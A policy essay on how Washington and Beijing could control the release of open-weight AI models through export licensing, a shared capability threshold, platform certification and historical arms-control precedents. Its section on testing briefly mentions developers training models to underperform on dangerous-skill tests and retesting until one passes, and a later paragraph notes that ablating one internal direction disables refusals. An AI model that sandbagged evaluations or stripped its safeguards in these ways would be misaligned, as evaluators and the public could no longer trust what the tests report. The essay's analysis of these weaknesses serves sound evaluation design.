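The simplest way to stop a release would be to require an ordinary license instead of the automatic one. China's regulations on technology exports give the commerce ministry 30 working days to decide on an ordinary application and another 15 to check the contract, nine weeks in all. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after it opened the model to customers. If it had applied for an ordinary license on the day it opened K3, it might have had to wait until mid-September, and the ministry could still have refused.

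The ministries could also move a type of model from the restricted class to the prohibited one. They revise the catalogue themselves and have done so several times since 2001. The 2023 catalogue (商务部, *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录*) allows them to prohibit an export to protect national security, the public interest or public morals, grounds broad enough to cover almost any serious concern about AI.

Chinese authorities can restrict technology exports quickly when they want to. In August 2020, President Trump ordered a ban on American transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Three weeks later, China's commerce ministry added personalized recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. TikTok relies on such technology, so Beijing gained a say in any sale that included it.

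The rule on training data would let officials block a single model without changing the catalogue. If they concluded that a developer had used core data, the rule would prohibit the model, whatever its size. Outsiders rarely see training data, so they would have trouble telling a real data problem from a pretext.

Officials might not need to refuse a license. They could ask for more information or tell the developer that it is a bad time to publish. Yuyuan Tantian describes one purpose of the system as "targeted interception" of technology transfers that could endanger national security. That aim is narrower than closing the whole sector, and it is consistent with a system in which most applicants get a license immediately.

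Beijing still has strong reasons to leave releases alone, though. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries to follow the industry's progress and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that an export control is not a ban in most cases. The most likely result is that most releases continue and the government gains a routine way to stop an exceptional one.

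### Pressure behind closed doors

The ministry had already begun discussing stronger measures with companies in private. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June 2026 and says the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The press learned of the talks in July. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says officials consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones.

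The October draft is much milder than the strictest of those options. The companies may have persuaded the officials, or perhaps the officials wanted a legal framework first and will decide about particular models later. Either way, a developer that attended such a meeting knows the government is watching its next release and has good reason to ask before publishing.

Beijing's treatment of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, suggests what could happen to a developer that tries to move beyond Beijing's reach. Rong recounts that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation. In April 2026, the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment ordered the parties to cancel the deal,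 and in August Manus said it was independent again.

The case is relevant to the concern that a Chinese developer could publish weights through a foreign subsidiary. Beijing used investment rules unrelated to open models to undo the sale of a company that had already left China, but this took about eight months. If Manus had published a model's weights from Singapore in December, an order in April could not have reversed the release.

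### How do the two governments compare?

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can probably delay a particular release, but a lasting rule needs Congress | Ministries can revise the catalogue under existing law |
| Speed | Hours, in Anthropic's case | Weeks to change the catalogue, perhaps hours for a private instruction |
| Court review | Slow but independent, and judges may treat weights as speech | Available on paper, but unlikely to stop an order |
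| Informal pressure | Companies can resist in public and sue | Companies usually settle disagreements in private |
| Credibility to the other side | Easy to observe, but may not last | Easier to keep in force, but hard to observe |

Under China's technology-export regulations, a company that is refused a license can ask for an administrative review or sue. But the 2023 catalogue places technologies with both civilian and military uses, which could easily include a large AI model, under the separate export-control system. There, a company can ask only for an administrative review, and the result is final. Even where a lawsuit is possible, a developer that depends on official goodwill for its data centers and stock listings would hesitate to file one.

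Beijing can therefore give the order more easily, but Washington would find it harder to verify that Beijing had done so. Commerce's letter to Anthropic became public the day it arrived because the company objected and explained why its models had gone offline. If Chinese officials told Moonshot to hold back a model, Moonshot might say nothing publicly.

A decision not to release weights is also ambiguous, because companies sometimes keep a model closed for their own reasons. Alibaba did not publish the weights of the strongest version of Qwen 3.6. Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, because Alibaba has a large cloud business, and it went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. An American official could have mistaken the decision for government policy at the time.

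A rough calculation shows how slowly silence builds confidence. Suppose Washington starts out 50 percent sure that Beijing has privately banned releases above an agreed limit. If the ban exists, there is a 95 percent chance that three months pass without such a release. If it doesn't, the chance is still 40 percent, because few models are that strong. After three quiet months, Washington should be

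0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70 percent

sure of the ban, and after six quiet months about 85 percent. In the two-player game described earlier, each side needed to be 83 percent sure of the other when an outsider had a 40 percent chance of releasing a comparable model. On these invented numbers, Washington would need six months to get there, about as long as open models currently take to catch up with closed ones. A ban that Beijing published and explained would save much of that time.

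The license system could help here once it is in force. Every new open release above the line would need the ministry's permission, so Beijing could no longer present one as a private company's decision. If a release broke an agreement, either the ministry had approved it or the developer had violated Chinese law, and Washington could ask which. Beijing could also share its list of licensed releases without revealing anything about unreleased models. But because the ministry can start refusing licenses without a new law, it can resume granting them just as quietly, which makes a Chinese promise easy to reverse.

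Both countries' rules largely exempt technology that is already public. Under the American published exclusion and the Chinese draft, people could keep sharing the existing weights of gpt-oss or Kimi K3. Either government could narrow its exemption to exclude AI models, but that would not recall the copies people already have. If a Chinese developer published a model without a required license, the ministry could punish the company, but on a literal reading of the draft, the model would then be public technology and outside the controls.

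## What would a shared threshold for release look like?

The US and Chinese governments could each stop a particular release if they acted in time, but they have never agreed on which releases to stop. A shared threshold would settle that in advance, so a developer in either country would know whether it may publish a model's weights. Researchers, companies and policy writers in both countries have proposed ways to set one. Most of these proposals describe institutions and procedures but leave out the numbers a binding rule would need.

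### Proposals from both countries

In The Wire China, Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group rather than a treaty. Policy and technical experts, advised by each country's leading developers, would meet regularly to compare concerns and good practices. If that went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open models, help clear up misunderstandings, and later discuss red lines for closed models too. Loke and Casper don't say what the standards should contain. That is reasonable for a first meeting, but deciding it is the hardest part and would still have to be done later.

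MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes that a neutral technical body write standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control. Authorized auditors would test models against these standards and issue certificates. The United States could then require cloud companies, GitHub and Hugging Face to check that an open model from abroad had passed before hosting it. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

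The most detailed proposal comes from China. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red one. The framework recommends that an open model count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and that developers measure that ability after retraining the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

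Z.ai's involvement is encouraging, since a strict version of the framework would restrict the company's own products. But the framework is voluntary, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment about the model, its likely users and society's defenses, without a separate threshold for each. A company can work that way, but two governments that distrust each other would find it very hard to check each other's overall judgments.

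According to Quartz (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. Applying this rule would still require a definition of "sufficiently capable".

All these proposals leave room for agreement on hacking and biology, but agreement on loss of control is less certain. MacCarthy includes it, while Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence for including it.

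### What the APEC ministers signed

The United States and China have both endorsed one text that addresses open-source AI, a joint statement issued by digital ministers from the 21 APEC economies in Chengdu, China, on July 23, 2026. Its only paragraph on the subject encourages members to support open-source models and projects that have "strong security assurance" (APEC, 2026). China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, who chaired the meeting, called the statement APEC's first on AI to secure ministers' cooperation on open source, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

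The statement commits the ministers to almost nothing. They did not define "strong security assurance", name a test or say who would run one, and they acknowledged that members take different approaches to AI. Four days later Moonshot published Kimi K3, despite its weak cyber safeguards, and the statement gave no government grounds to object. The statement is mainly useful as an opening for negotiators, who could ask each other what "strong security assurance" means.

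### Four ways to draw the line

A threshold could limit how much computing power is used to train a published model, how dangerous the model is, how soon it comes out after comparable closed models, or how much risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download.

| Rule: no one may publish a model... | Who measures | How to get around it | Effect of more efficient training |
|---|---|---|---|
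| Above a set training computation or number of weights | The developer reports the computation, and anyone can count published weights | Underreport the training, or learn from a stronger model's answers | Allows more capable models every year |
| Above a set score on tests of dangerous skills | Government testers or approved auditors | Prepare the model to do badly on the tests | The limit holds, but more developers reach it |
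| Until closed models have had the same ability for a set time | Whoever compares open and closed models | Dispute which closed model counts and when the wait began | The wait stays the same, but the ability allowed keeps rising |
| That adds more than a set amount of risk | The developer today, outside testers under an agreement | Publish in small steps | The steps come faster and from more developers |

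A limit on computation or size is the easiest to write down, and China's draft export rules contain both. Neither measures danger, though. GLM-5.3, for example, is much smaller than Kimi K3 but better at hacking. Negotiators could also disagree about which weights to count. Thinking Machines, an American developer, released the open model Inkling in July 2026 with 975 billion weights, of which it uses about 41 billion for a typical prompt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). A limit of 100 billion would ban Inkling if it applied to all the weights, but allow it if it applied only to those used for a typical prompt.

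Developers can also get more ability from the same computation. Anthropic complains that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Training methods also keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in January 2029 will produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ in January 2027. To keep the limit at the same level of ability, the governments would have to lower it to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Nobody knows the rate of improvement well enough to set that schedule now.

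A limit on measured ability avoids this, because a hacking test gives the same result however cheaply the developer trained the model. It is the only one of the four rules aimed directly at the harm. Many companies already use something similar internally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and lists capability thresholds among their shared components. These thresholds are levels of ability that would call for new safeguards.

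Testing is the difficult part, because a developer could train its model to fail the known tests and leave users to restore the skill. Tse and colleagues recommend retraining the model for harm before testing it, which would expose much of this hidden ability. They describe ordinary tests as giving only a lower bound on what a model can do in the worst case. The limit also needs a safety margin below the dangerous level, and that margin has to grow as retraining gets cheaper, since a hobbyist in 2029 might be able to close a gap that only a professional team can close in 2027.

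Countries would also disagree about where the danger starts. Tse and colleagues would let the threshold depend partly on how well a society can withstand attacks, so the same model could be acceptable in one country and not in another. But a developer can't publish weights only for countries with strong defenses. A shared limit would have to suit countries with weak defenses, or the US and China would have to admit that they had accepted the risk on those countries' behalf.

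### A fixed delay

Under a delay rule, a developer could publish a model only after a set period, say six months, had passed since closed models reached the same ability. This would guarantee defenders a head start, but it would not cap what people can eventually download, because the permitted level would keep rising with the best closed models, six months behind them.

The effect of a six-month wait would depend heavily on when it began. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and in August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. If the wait had begun with Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai would have had to hold its model until October 7. If it had begun with the release of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, Z.ai would have had to hold it until December 9. If only the public release of the same model counted, the wait might never have begun, since Anthropic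 never released Mythos Preview to the public. A closed company could then hold back its open competitors indefinitely by keeping its best model private.

Someone would also have to decide when an open model had caught up, which takes a lot of judgment. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks, but few models had been tested on all of them. The analysts had to decide case by case whether an untested model might have reached a given score first, and they excluded results where one probably had. A company whose release depended on such a decision would contest it.

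A longer delay would be a bigger setback for open developers than it sounds in months. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on its general index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and equals four months of progress. At that pace, a 12-month delay would leave open models about 24 points behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that would keep it permanently in second place. Requiring open models to trail a frontier led by American companies would look much like such an agreement, although Chinese companies could still compete for first place with closed models.

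Washington could make the rule more attractive by adding a duty to publish. The closest existing proposal, in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, would exempt closed American laboratories from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan is meant to win users from Chinese models, so Beijing would be unlikely to welcome it as it stands. But as part of a joint delay, it would give Chinese users older American models that Washington could not later switch off.

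### How small steps add up

Many developers already use some form of marginal-risk test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that open releases should be judged by how much they raise or lower a risk compared with existing alternatives. Thinking Machines applied such a test before publishing Inkling, as it explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and retrained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. The retrained versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did, so the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

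As with DeepSeek's release policy, a threshold based on the best public model causes trouble when developers release models one after another. Suppose two governments agreed that no new model may score more than 5 points above the best public model on a risk test. If the best public model scores 40 and four developers release models in turn, the fourth could score 60 without anyone breaking the rule.

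| Release | Best public score before | New model's score | Permitted? | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | Yes | 5 |
| B | 45 | 50 | Yes | 10 |
| C | 50 | 55 | Yes | 15 |
| D | 55 | 60 | Yes | 20 |

The public level has risen by 20 points without anyone breaking the rule. After *n* such releases, the level is 40 + 5*n*, so the rule limits how much each release can raise it but not how often developers can release models. If the four developers took turns and each published a new model every three months, they could reach 100 in nine months, provided they could build models that good. One company could do the same alone by publishing four versions in place of one.

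The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls this "risk creep". In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six large American developers refer to competitors' models when deciding how much protection their own models need. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

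Five points may also matter more at some score levels than at others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical biology skills, and that the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. If those models scored below the experts, a single permitted five-point increase could have brought public models up to the experts' level.

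Most dangerous-skill tests are too small to measure such a step anyway. If a model would succeed at half of all tasks of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of *n* tasks has a standard error of √(0.25/*n*). ExploitBench has 41 tasks, which gives an error of about 8 points. A 5-point difference is only about two tasks. Reducing the error to one point would take 2,500 tasks. A developer whose model scored just above the limit could retest slightly different versions until one scored below it by luck.

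Comparing scores can also miss the danger of an equally capable model that is easier to use. Williams and colleagues note that criminals may not know which existing model would help them most, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. A small model that matched Kimi K3 on every test would add nothing under the 5-point rule, but it would bring K3's abilities to people who can't afford the hardware K3 needs. Thinking Machines says it did consider accessibility for Inkling.

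One fix is to compare every release with the public level on a fixed date. If that level was 40, release A is allowed and B, C and D are not. This works, but it turns the marginal-risk rule into an ordinary limit of 45 on measured ability. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is less of a concern if the US and China, which have most of the leading developers, share the standard, although Mistral would still be outside it.

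Another fix is a yearly budget shared by all developers, such as 5 points. *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the whole approach but mentions a permitted rate of increase as a possible fix, which its author had not seen anyone propose. A yearly budget would slow the rise and make it predictable. But developers would race to use it up, since the first to publish in January could take all 5 points.

The most workable threshold would probably combine several of these rules. Computation and size are good enough for deciding which developers must give notice, because a mistake at that stage leads only to an unnecessary test. A fixed limit on measured ability should determine whether they may publish. The governments could review that limit once a year, and they should apply the marginal-risk test during the review, looking at the total rise in risk since the agreement began.

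### Enforcement through hosting platforms

MacCarthy's idea of making platforms check certificates has practical appeal because developers who want users have to put their weights on one of the few platforms where people look for them. If all of those platforms required a certificate, they would block most uncertified commercial releases before the first download, and the governments would have to supervise a handful of companies instead of every developer.

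It would work much less well against copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that sites like Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their policies, because they host huge numbers of models and testing what each could do after retraining takes a lot of computing power. Tse and colleagues add that when someone uploads a modified version, the original's conditions of use often get lost. A site can automatically recognize an exact copy of a banned file, but not a lightly retrained copy with a new name.

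The rule would also have to cover both countries' platforms, with each government giving its own platforms the same order. China bans Hugging Face, and Chinese developers can publish on ModelScope, a Chinese site, so an American certificate requirement alone would move a rejected model from one site to another. Even under a joint rule, rejected models could still spread through private file sharing and hosts in third countries. A determined attacker would look there, but ordinary companies mostly wouldn't, and losing them as customers might be enough to make a developer apply for the certificate.

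MacCarthy would have American platforms check only "foreign-origin" open models, most of which are Chinese, and this flaw would matter to the Chinese government. He wants the tests themselves to apply to all models, so the simplest correction is to have the platforms check American ones as well.

### One model, from notification to publication

Suppose the two governments have adopted the combined rule. Developers must give 60 days' notice before publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They may not publish the model if it scores above 50 out of 100 on a hacking test after testers have retrained it to do harm. In this example, a Chinese company wants to publish a model called Heron, which it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

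The company notifies Beijing and deposits a hash of the weights, a short code that identifies the file. Beijing then tells Washington that a large model is coming. Even this could fail. Beijing might pass on very little, because companies like to keep launches secret and American competitors would value two months' warning. If the company reported slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, Washington would need its training records to disprove the figure.

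Chinese government testers then examine Heron and report a score of 46. The US government wants to run its own test, but the need to keep the questions secret is a serious obstacle. A good hacking test uses unpublished flaws, because a model may have already learned the answers to published ones, but an unpublished flaw can also be used in an attack. Biology questions can teach the knowledge they test. If the American testers sent their questions to China, they would also have to worry that the company would use the questions to train its next model.

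The alternative is to send Heron's weights to the American testers. That would be almost unthinkable with a closed model, but the company plans to publish Heron's weights in a few weeks anyway, so it loses very little if the model passes. If Heron fails, the US government is left with a working copy of a hacking model too dangerous to publish, and could use it against China. Nobody knows the result until the test is over, so Beijing would be most reluctant to share the models that most need a second opinion.

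A sealed computer in a third country might get around this. Each side would load its part, and the machine would run the test, output only the score, and then erase everything. Both governments would have to trust the machine. Until they did, they could base the test on flaws that software makers had recently repaired, which would make it weaker but let both sides see it.

Even if Beijing agrees to a shared threshold, American and Chinese testers could honestly get different scores for the same model, because results depend on how long the model may work and on the software around it. The agreement would have to fix both beforehand and include a rule for cases where the scores still differ. If a disagreement blocks publication, either government can veto the other's models by reporting a high score. Otherwise, each can approve whatever its own companies build.

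A third tester could settle the disagreement, with the middle score deciding. If testers in Singapore found 52, that would be the middle of the three scores (46, 52 and 54), and the company could not publish. An American score of 90 would not change the result, because one dishonest tester can't move the middle score outside the range of the other two. Two testers working together could, so the governments would probably argue longest about who the third tester should be.

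After Heron failed, the company could remove some of the model's dangerous skills and apply again, or sell access through an API. If Heron had passed, the company would have published it, and anyone could have compared the published file's hash with the one the company had deposited.

Including a month for the dispute, the process takes about three months, which could nearly double the four-month lag on Epoch AI's general index if developers did not start early. Developers would dislike the delay, but Z.ai has shown that a company can sell a model before publishing it. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. The public still gained access to GLM-5.3's hacking skills, because no limit could have blocked publication of the weights.

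### Objections and replies

Critics suspect that closed companies want release rules to protect themselves from cheaper competitors. Amodei has answered that he "never advocated" a ban on open weights (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). His proposal would test closed models too, but only closed developers can offer monitoring as a safeguard, so even a neutral rule could leave them as the only sellers of the most capable models. The industry letter of July 2026 warns that such concentration creates single points of failure (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed it (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

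This objection is a good reason to keep the limit high and the tests cheap. Governments could pay for the testing, so that small developers wouldn't have to hire four outside organizations as Thinking Machines did. A narrow limit would also restrict much less than some past proposals, such as the bills in Congress that AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticizes. Those bills would have allowed open release only for low-risk frontier models and made even downloading others a crime. Any limit would still give closed companies some protection, which is a real drawback, but the Manhattan Institute's proposed duty to publish older models would offset some of it.

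Even supporters of cooperation worry that safety standards could be used as trade weapons. Loke and Casper warn of the temptation to use them this way, and MacCarthy compares the possible treatment of Chinese models to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that Washington would be more credible if American companies published frontier models too, since both countries would then give up something comparable. He wants the government to promise a total of tens of billions of dollars to companies that develop open models meeting set standards for performance and safety.

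Hedlin is right that symmetry would help, but paying for more open frontier models to get an agreement on limiting them could easily raise the capability of publicly available models before the agreement is reached. Tying the payments to the same tests would reduce that risk. Keeping the standard narrow would be a cheaper safeguard. Neither government could easily turn it into a general trade barrier if it covered only hacking and biology, used the same pass mark for every country's models and left out matters such as political censorship.

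Researchers would lose the ability to study the weights of models above the limit, which access to a closed model can't replace. Thinking Machines points out that scientists learned how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights. They found, for example, that removing a single direction in a model's internal calculations can switch refusals off. Tse and colleagues think access for approved researchers would preserve many of these benefits. A company could also let outsiders retrain a model on its own servers, as Thinking Machines does with its Tinker service. Under both arrangements, someone would choose the researchers, and might not choose a graduate student in Nairobi or a critic of the company. If the limit were high, those researchers could still study every open model below it, which today means almost all of them.

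## What happened when states tried to control technologies that had already spread?

A shared rule on releasing AI models would be new, but governments have often tried to control technologies that many people already had, with widely varying results. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed all their declared stockpiles, while the US government gave up most of its limits on encryption.

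| Technology and rule | How far it had spread | What the rule covers | How others check | Who stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Huge Cold War stocks, and a chemical industry in most countries | Possession, transfer and use | Declarations and inspections | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria cheated |
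| Biological weapons, 1972 | A few state programs, and microbes in ordinary laboratories | Development, possession and transfer | No inspections | Israel and a few others | A huge secret Soviet program |
| Encryption, US limits of the 1990s | Published methods and free programs | Export | Licensing | Software makers abroad | Washington dropped most limits in 2000 |
| Missiles and drones, 1987 | Soviet-made missiles in many armies | Export | No inspections | China, North Korea, Iran, Pakistan | Some programs ended, but outsiders became sellers |
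| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Most armies | Possession, transfer and use | Mainly annual self-reports | United States, Russia, China | Members destroyed over 53 million mines, and five later left |

### Banning a purpose: chemical and biological weapons

Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1972 to 1992, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. They could not simply ban dangerous chemicals, because some also had civilian uses. Waterworks use chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, and one ingredient of mustard gas is also used in ballpoint ink.

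The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals by purpose rather than by substance, a rule called the general-purpose criterion. In the text published by PacLII, a legal database, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. The University of Oslo's copy defines a toxic chemical as anything that kills or harms through its effect on life processes, whatever its origin. A new poison is therefore banned as soon as someone makes it as a weapon. Members added the Soviet-designed Novichok nerve agents to the inspectors' lists only in 2019, but holding them as weapons was already illegal.

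*Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority CWC, explains that new members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have 30 days to send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors watched governments destroy their stocks, and they still visit civilian factories. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspections did not stop it from cheating. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns.

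Negotiators would not have to rewrite a purpose test for every new AI model. But inspectors can often infer a chemical's purpose from its quantity, and they could not do the same with a model. A government with a thousand tonnes of nerve agent can't plausibly claim it is for medical research. One copy of GLM-5.3 is enough for either a hospital's security staff or a criminal group, and having a thousand copies would not reveal the owner's purpose. A developer that publishes weights also makes them available to people with many different purposes, so it could not use the test to determine whether it may publish.

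The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies a similar test but has no inspectors. It lets members keep microbes and toxins only in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then greatly expanded its weapons program, partly under cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, described the program after defecting in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Members spent six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheating and would expose companies' secrets.

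Microbes resemble model weights more closely than any other weapon in the table does, because they can multiply. An inspector who counts a country's vials of anthrax learns little about how much it could have next month. But someone who wants a weapon still has to grow the organism, keep it alive and spread it, which takes equipment and practical skill, while running downloaded weights takes only a server and ordinary software.

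The closest thing to a worldwide recall came after smallpox was eradicated, when the World Health Organization persuaded dozens of laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to one of two sites, in the United States and the Soviet Union. By 1984, only those two sites officially had the virus. In 2014, workers clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s. Three years later, Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail.

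That recall largely worked because there were few holders and almost all of them cooperated. Even the same level of cooperation would fail with files. Suppose 1,000 people hold a model and each has a 99 percent chance of deleting it when asked. On average ten copies would remain, and the chance that everyone deletes theirs is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004 percent. Destroying 99 percent of the world's nerve gas would remove 99 percent of the danger. Deleting 99 percent of the copies of a model would remove almost none, because any one of the rest can supply everybody again.

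Another difference is how much states want the technology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical and biological weapons were easy to give up because they are unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones, and that restraint will probably be harder with AI than in any earlier case because AI is valuable to both armies and businesses. The Soviet program is partial counterevidence, since Moscow evidently valued germ weapons highly. The argument also applies more strongly to limits on building AI than to limits on releasing it, because a government that stops its developers from releasing weights can still use the models itself, which it could not do with a weapon it had given up.

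### Encryption: when the controlled item is information

Encryption is the closest precedent for open weights because it too is information that anyone can copy. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US government put strong encryption on the same export list as tanks and missiles, largely because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

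The encryption methods were already public. The government had published its own standard in 1977, and academics published RSA, which is still widely used, the following year. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which users soon copied abroad. Federal officials investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case.

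The only products companies could easily export were weakened ones, usually with 40-bit keys, and these became less secure as computers improved. A key of *k* bits has 2*ᵏ* possible values, so an attacker could find a 40-bit key in at most about 1.1 trillion attempts. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found one in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers. At that speed, searching the same share of all 56-bit keys would have taken 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long, about 26 years. Yet in 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days.

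The US government also tried to build its own access into encryption. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government recover each chip's key. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it, and a researcher soon found a way around the recovery feature.

Meanwhile, foreign companies sold encryption that American companies could not export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. Online shopping had also made strong encryption useful to millions of people, and the lawsuits over source code as speech were going badly for the government. In January 2000, the government let companies sell consumer products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. People who published encryption source code only had to notify the government.

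The old limits on encryption exports caused harm even after they ended. Many websites still supported the weak encryption made for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

Foreign substitutes would weaken a rule that covered only American models in the same way, but this history is weaker evidence against a joint US–China rule. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, so stopping one company from publishing achieved little. Few developers outside the US and China, however, can train a model like Kimi K3. The interests at stake also differ, because encryption mainly protects its users, while the release rules discussed here are meant for models that could help users attack others.

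### What Wassenaar exempts

The main international rules on exporting software come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each applies them through its own export law. Russia is a member, but China isn't.

Wassenaar's General Software Note has an exemption much like the American published exclusion, covering most software "in the public domain" even if someone still owns the copyright. The United Arab Emirates, which is not a member, has copied the note into its law. As published by UAE Legislation, the note also exempts software sold in ordinary shops, except information security software, which includes encryption. That exception doesn't apply to public-domain software, so a free program can escape controls that apply to a commercial one doing the same job.

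When Wassenaar tightened its encryption rules in December 1998, even friendly governments did not all apply the exemption for public-domain software in the same way. GNU, a free-software project, quoted Finnish officials who said that nothing would change for such software. It had also heard that a Danish ministry had told someone to stop offering PGP for download, and that Australia had changed the wording in its own rules so that free encryption software was no longer exempt.

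The exemption covers much more than encryption. Global Affairs Canada publishes a similar exemption for technology, meaning technical information. The EU (2025) exempts public-domain information even from its controls on nuclear technology. The usual reasoning is that requiring a license for something already public would burden law-abiding exporters without keeping it from anyone.

Most published weights would probably meet the definition, but some AI licenses restrict who may receive a model, which could exclude it. A US–China rule would have to depart from this tradition by requiring permission for publication itself, as China's draft export rules already do.

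In December 2013 Wassenaar also tried to control hacking tools, after European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. Its members listed the systems that create, deliver and control "intrusion software", meaning programs that secretly get past a device's defenses, along with the technology for developing such programs. They left the programs themselves off the list so that an ordinary user's infected phone wouldn't contain a controlled item.

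Security researchers found the wording far too broad. When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, companies and researchers sent more than 260 comments. Many warned that an engineer might need an export license to report a flaw to a foreign software maker, or to discuss it with a colleague from another country. The US government withdrew the draft and asked the other members to renegotiate. In 2017 the members exempted the sharing of technology for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

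The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software gave governments a legal reason to refuse a sale, but not all of them wanted to refuse. Israel is not a member but applies similar lists, and it licensed exports of the Pegasus spyware, which several governments used against journalists. Free tools such as Metasploit, which both security testers and criminals use, stayed outside the controls because they were publicly available.

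China's draft entry on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery carries a similar risk of hindering defenders, since a program that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who fix them. Negotiators on AI could reduce that risk by consulting defenders before choosing the wording.

### Missiles, drones and the number 500

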